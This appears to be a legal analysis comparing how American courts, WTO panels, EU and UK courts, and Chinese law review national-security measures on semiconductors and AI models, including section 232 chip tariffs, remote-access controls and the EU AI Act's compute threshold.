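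When importers sued over the steel tariffs, the courts reviewed very little of the evidence. In *USP Holdings v. United States* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears trade appeals, refused to consider whether the Commerce Secretary's finding was arbitrary. It checked only whether officials had followed the statute, and held that the threat to national security did not have to be imminent. The same court had already rejected a claim that section 232 gives presidents unlimited power, because the Supreme Court had upheld the law in a 1976 case about fees on imported oil. Because of that 1976 decision, the ruling against IEEPA tariffs in *Learning Resources* does not undermine charges under section 232.

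The Commerce Department opened a section 232 investigation into semiconductors in April 2025 and reported in December. In a proclamation of 14 January 2026, Trump accepted its finding that chip imports threatened national security. The main evidence was that the United States fully manufactures only about a tenth of the chips it needs. He imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI308, but exempted chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs and public agencies.

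The evidence that the United States depends on foreign chips is good, and much of it can be checked against trade and production figures. The tariff has little to do with that dependence. A country that wanted to rely less on foreign chips would make the ones it uses more expensive or subsidise local factories, but Trump exempted most of the AI chips that Americans use. The tariff falls mainly on chips that enter the country and leave again, such as H200s from Taiwan that stop in the United States for BIS-required testing before going to China. The rate matches the government's promised share of those sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so taxing the chips on entry was a convenient way to collect the money.

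Trump could defend the tariff as the first step in a wider plan, since he said in January that broader chip tariffs might follow. A court would probably accept that defense or never have to consider it. The companies best placed to sue are those that pay the tariff, and most would rather pay it than lose their sales to China.

The finding could also be used long after the facts behind it have changed. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit let Trump rely on the original report to double the steel tariff on Turkey after the statute's deadlines had passed. A president could therefore cite the December 2025 chip report for much broader tariffs years later, even if new American factories had made its production figures outdated.

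## Reviewers outside the United States

American courts upheld the 2018 steel tariffs without asking whether imports threatened national security. Several countries challenged the tariffs at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels examined the claim more closely and ruled against the United States in December 2022. Foreign and international rulings cannot cancel a BIS control, but they show how the same rationale would fare under other tests, some much stricter than the one in *Changji*.

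### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids most bans and quotas on exports. As an exception, Article XXI lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests (quoted in *The Russia*, International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019). The action must also relate to nuclear materials, or to arms or other goods traded to supply a military, or be taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

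No WTO panel interpreted the exception in Article XXI until 2019. Russia had stopped many goods from crossing its territory on the way from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the article left the whole matter to Russia.

The dispute was over how much the words "which it considers" let a state decide for itself. HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019) sets out the three readings that the panel weighed. The narrowest would let the state decide only whether its action was necessary. The second would also let it decide whether it had acted to protect an essential security interest. The broadest would also let it decide whether there was a war or emergency, which would leave a panel nothing to judge. The panel left necessity to the state and kept the other two questions for itself, so the exception was "not totally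 'self-judging'", a phrase quoted by Mayer Brown (2019).

The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, regardless of who had caused it. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *WTO panel*, it relied on the worsening relations between Russia and Ukraine since March 2014 and on UN General Assembly resolutions about them.

The panel asked for much less on Russia's reasons for acting. A state mostly defines its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must at least plausibly protect them. Russia had barely described the emergency, but the panel found its description "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war. A state in a milder dispute would have to explain more. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, calls Russia's win an unusual result for a WTO dispute.

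#### The steel rulings and the American objection

China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought the cases against American steel and aluminium tariffs that WTO panels decided in December 2022. The Commerce Secretary had found that worldwide overproduction was weakening the American steel and aluminium industries. The panels held that this was not an emergency in international relations, which requires serious tension between states, so they did not have to decide whether the tariffs were necessary. Section 232 lets a president treat an industry's poor health as a security threat, but the GATT, as these panels read it, does not.

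The United States appealed in January 2023 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending.

American officials say that the phrase "which it considers" governs the whole exception, including whether an emergency exists. They also argue that a trade panel has neither the knowledge nor the authority to judge a state's security, and that a country harmed by a security measure can seek compensation without any ruling on why the measure was imposed. Some history supports them, since in 1949 the GATT's members rejected by a large majority Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licensing. But if the United States is right, any government can protect any industry by calling it vital to security, and no panel can object.

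#### China's complaint about chips

China filed its complaint about American chip controls on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. The US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* listed the case, DS615, as pending in January 2026. China alleges that the controls break rules on equal treatment of trading partners and on how governments publish and administer trade rules, among others. A complainant can ask for a panel if 60 days of consultations fail, but no panel seems to have ruled on the case in almost four years.

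If a country challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization, the United States would have two possible defenses. One is to claim an emergency in its relations with China. But it has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers, and KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the two governments have made progress on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. A WTO panel found no emergency in the steel market, and another panel might not find one here.

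The clause on goods that "directly or indirectly" supply a military fits BIS's stated reason better. To rely on it, the United States would need evidence that a chip sold to a commercial AI company ends up serving the Chinese army, and that evidence is the weakest part of its case.

Malaysia could also complain, because it now needs licences for chips that most other countries can import without them. The United States has no dispute with Malaysia that looks like an emergency, so it would have to argue that the danger comes from China and only passes through Malaysia.

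#### Cloud and API access

Renting out chips and answering prompts are services, so a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), would govern direct limits on them. Its Article XIV bis has the same phrase as Article XXI, "which it considers necessary", and the same emergency clause. Its military clause covers services that provision a military establishment. A panel would probably divide the article as the 2019 panel divided Article XXI.

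China might never get that far, though. The GATS has no general ban on export restrictions, and its main duties protect foreign companies that sell services, not foreign customers who buy them, such as a Chinese start-up that loses access to an American model. By contrast, the remote access rule works by licensing hardware, so the GATT would apply to most of it.

### Proof for European blacklists

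The European Union demands far more evidence for freezing one person's assets than the WTO demands in its cases. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN committee listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told Kadi the reasons for it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then sent him the UN committee's summary of its reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list without any other evidence.

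The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013) that a sanctions listing needs "a sufficiently solid factual basis". EU courts must check whether at least one of the reasons given is true and strong enough to support the listing alone. If the listed person disputes the reasons, the authority bears the burden of proving them.

The summary gave five reasons. The judges rejected the claim that Kadi's firms in Albania had passed money to extremists, because it gave no dates and named neither the firms nor the extremists. The other four were specific enough, but the Commission could not support them. One relied on a militant leader's alleged statement that Kadi's charity had helped fighters in Bosnia. Kadi said he did not know the man, and the Commission produced nothing the judges could use to test the statement. Another was that in 1992 Kadi had hired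 a man with alleged links to Osama bin Laden. The court thought this might have justified listing him in 2002 but did not justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

An EU listing with no more explanation than Lutnick's letter would fail this test, because officials must give "individual, specific and concrete reasons". The Pentagon's listing of DJI might also have failed. The D.C. Circuit inferred that DJI had used tax breaks it qualified for and gave no weight to its lawyers' denial. The EU courts in Luxembourg would probably have required the authority to answer that denial with evidence.

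Kadi's case also matters for officials who adopt somebody else's finding, as BIS may have done when it issued the remote access rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The judges disregarded every reason that the Commission could not support without the UN committee's files, though they did not fault it merely for lacking them.

The judges also scrutinize secret evidence more closely. They can see all of it and decide whether it needs to stay secret. If it does not and officials still refuse to disclose it, the judges ignore it. If it does need to stay secret, they can give it less weight because the person could not respond to it.

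European law is more lenient about notice than the D.C. Circuit's decision for Hesai, which normally requires notice before the first listing. A European authority can list someone for the first time without warning, so that they cannot move their money first, and must hear them beforehand only when it renews the listing.

This strict review protects people and companies that officials have named. In *Rosneft* (2017), the same court considered EU sanctions on Russia's oil industry, which required licences to export certain technology. It gave officials wide discretion and asked only whether such general measures were manifestly inappropriate. An EU rule on all chip exports would therefore face a test not much stricter than the American ones, while an EU order against one chip buyer might face the test in *Kadi*.

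### A presumption that the developer can rebut

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for danger, as BIS did with its 10^26 threshold in 2025, but at a tenth of that level. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, but developers can contest this. The Act defines these capabilities as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the frontier advances.

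The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it.
2. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission examines the arguments. If the developer has not made its case, the Commission must reject them and the model counts as risky.
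4. The Commission publishes a list of the models that pose systemic risk and keeps it up to date.

The developer bears the burden of proof, according to the summary of the Commission's guidelines in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). In *Kadi*, the authority bore it. The difference is defensible because the developer has the test results and can keep selling its model even if it loses the argument, whereas Kadi could not use his money. The classification also applies to every developer above the threshold, and the duties it imposes are to assess and reduce risks.

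Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model for translating between European languages, and the model is two years behind the leading ones at coding and biology. A fixed threshold would put it in the same category as frontier models. Under the AI Act, the company could submit its benchmark results and would probably avoid the extra duties.

The timing makes this harder. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they often know before training ends that they will cross 10^25, and Orrick confirms that the deadline can arrive during training. The company would then have to argue about an unfinished model's abilities using partial results or predictions.

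The rebuttal also helps only when a model is above the threshold but not dangerous. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold as risky, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware, whereas BIS promised in 2025 only to consider better measures.

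The European threshold would also cover any of Anthropic's 2026 models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which BIS's old threshold would have missed. Developers can shrink a large model by distillation, a problem the guidelines address in part. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that officials look at the original model's compute when deciding whether a smaller version is a general-purpose model at all.

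No developer seems to have publicly used the rebuttal by early December 2026. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information, about safety, copyright and training data, on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer might have tried a rebuttal privately, since the Commission must publish which models it classifies but not the arguments it rejects. Some developers may not have tried, because most of the relevant ones had signed a code of practice on managing these risks, as Commission officials wrote in an answer to common questions, and because companies that market their models as among the best in the world have little wish to prove that they are not.

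### Singling out one company in Britain

On 9 October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the UK financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), five of nine UK Supreme Court justices set the order aside. Ministers had told Parliament that this bank had particular problems, but in court they relied on the general risk that somebody would use a bank to pay for nuclear equipment. That risk also applied to comparable banks, which the Treasury had not cut off. The majority found that singling out one bank was arbitrary, and disproportionate to any benefit the order could bring.

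British judges ask four questions when a measure limits a fundamental right such as the right to property. The table applies them to a hypothetical British order, modelled on Lutnick's, that cuts off every foreigner's access to one company's AI model.

| Question | Order against one AI provider |
|---|---|
| Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? | Yes, if the aim is to keep hacking tools from hostile intelligence services |
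| Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? | Doubtful if those services can get the same help from a rival model |
| Would a less intrusive measure have worked? | Probably, such as exempting the provider's own staff or requiring a better filter |
| Does the measure strike a fair balance between the company and the public? | Depends on how many customers lose access, for how long, and how much danger the order removes |

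The rational connection question would decide most cases. Anthropic said that eight models could reproduce the demonstration that worried officials. If that is true, the risk resembles the one in *Bank Mellat*, because it comes with capable AI models in general. But if the bypass had exposed abilities that only Mythos had, the government would have a good reason to treat one company differently. The outcome would depend on a test that officials could run before issuing the order.

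That argument would be weaker in an American court, where DJI lost on a similar one, and British courts do not always accept it either. The UK government froze the assets of the businessman Eugene Shvidler after Russia invaded Ukraine. He complained that ministers had treated him differently from other wealthy Russian businessmen, but he lost in the UK Supreme Court in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), with one justice dissenting.

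The majority in *Shvidler* held that judges must decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, but must give ministers a wide margin on national security and foreign policy. That margin extends to all four questions of the proportionality test. But judges know as much as a minister about how a measure affects its target, so they need not defer on that.

The justices also let ministers rely on reasons they had not given when they first imposed the sanctions, because the ministers had kept the decision under review until the hearing. This gives the government a large advantage. A British minister who sent a letter with little explanation in June could defend the order in September with a full technical report, if he still stood by it. American judges, by contrast, refused to let the Pentagon's lawyers fill gaps in its reports on WuXi and DJI. New reasons do not always help, though.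 In *Bank Mellat*, the Treasury changed its reasons and lost on both the old and the new ones.

The justices in *Bank Mellat* also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have warned the bank and heard its reply before issuing the order. Ministers can skip this if a warning would defeat the order's purpose, but the bank, like Anthropic in June, could have rearranged its affairs just as easily after the order as before it.

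### China's objection and China's own controls

China responded to the remote access rule on 17 November 2026. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said that the United States "keeps overstretching the concept of national security" (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, in the state newspaper Global Times). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said that the rule departed from an agreement between the two countries' leaders (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

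Neither ministry, as reported, denied that Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad or that the Chinese army could benefit. They complained that security was being defined too broadly, but the 2019 panel left states most of the freedom to define it. China would have a better case if it challenged the evidence that commercial rentals help the army.

A month earlier, China had cited national security to justify its own proposed controls. On 16 October, two ministries proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. KSL reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

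A parameter count is easy to check but probably a worse proxy for danger than training compute. A developer can train a smaller model for longer, or distil a large model into one just below the threshold. Officials could still catch such models under the clause on leading abilities, but KSL's account does not explain how they would measure those abilities.

The Chinese procedure was in one way more orderly than the American one in June, because the ministries published a draft and took comments for a month. But their requirement that exporters register any export of the listed technologies took effect immediately and covered deals already in progress, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The article suggests that officials want the data to help them decide what to license. Neither the ministries nor BIS has made clear what counts as exporting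 an AI model.

Chinese companies have few ways to contest the reasons for export controls. China's Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits against generally binding rules, and against acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, so a company cannot ask a court to strike a technology from the list. If officials refuse a licence under the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military and dual-use goods, the exporter can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final. Separate regulations on technology trade, which govern the October list, have allowed exporters to sue over a refusal, but the court would review only that refusal, not the security finding behind the list.

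In 2014 the WTO ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, which China had defended on environmental grounds, and China dropped them the next year. China and the EU, unlike the United States, have joined a substitute system for WTO appeals, so an EU complaint about China's new controls could end in a binding ruling. The panel would first have to decide whether a model sent over the internet is a good, because the GATT covers only goods.
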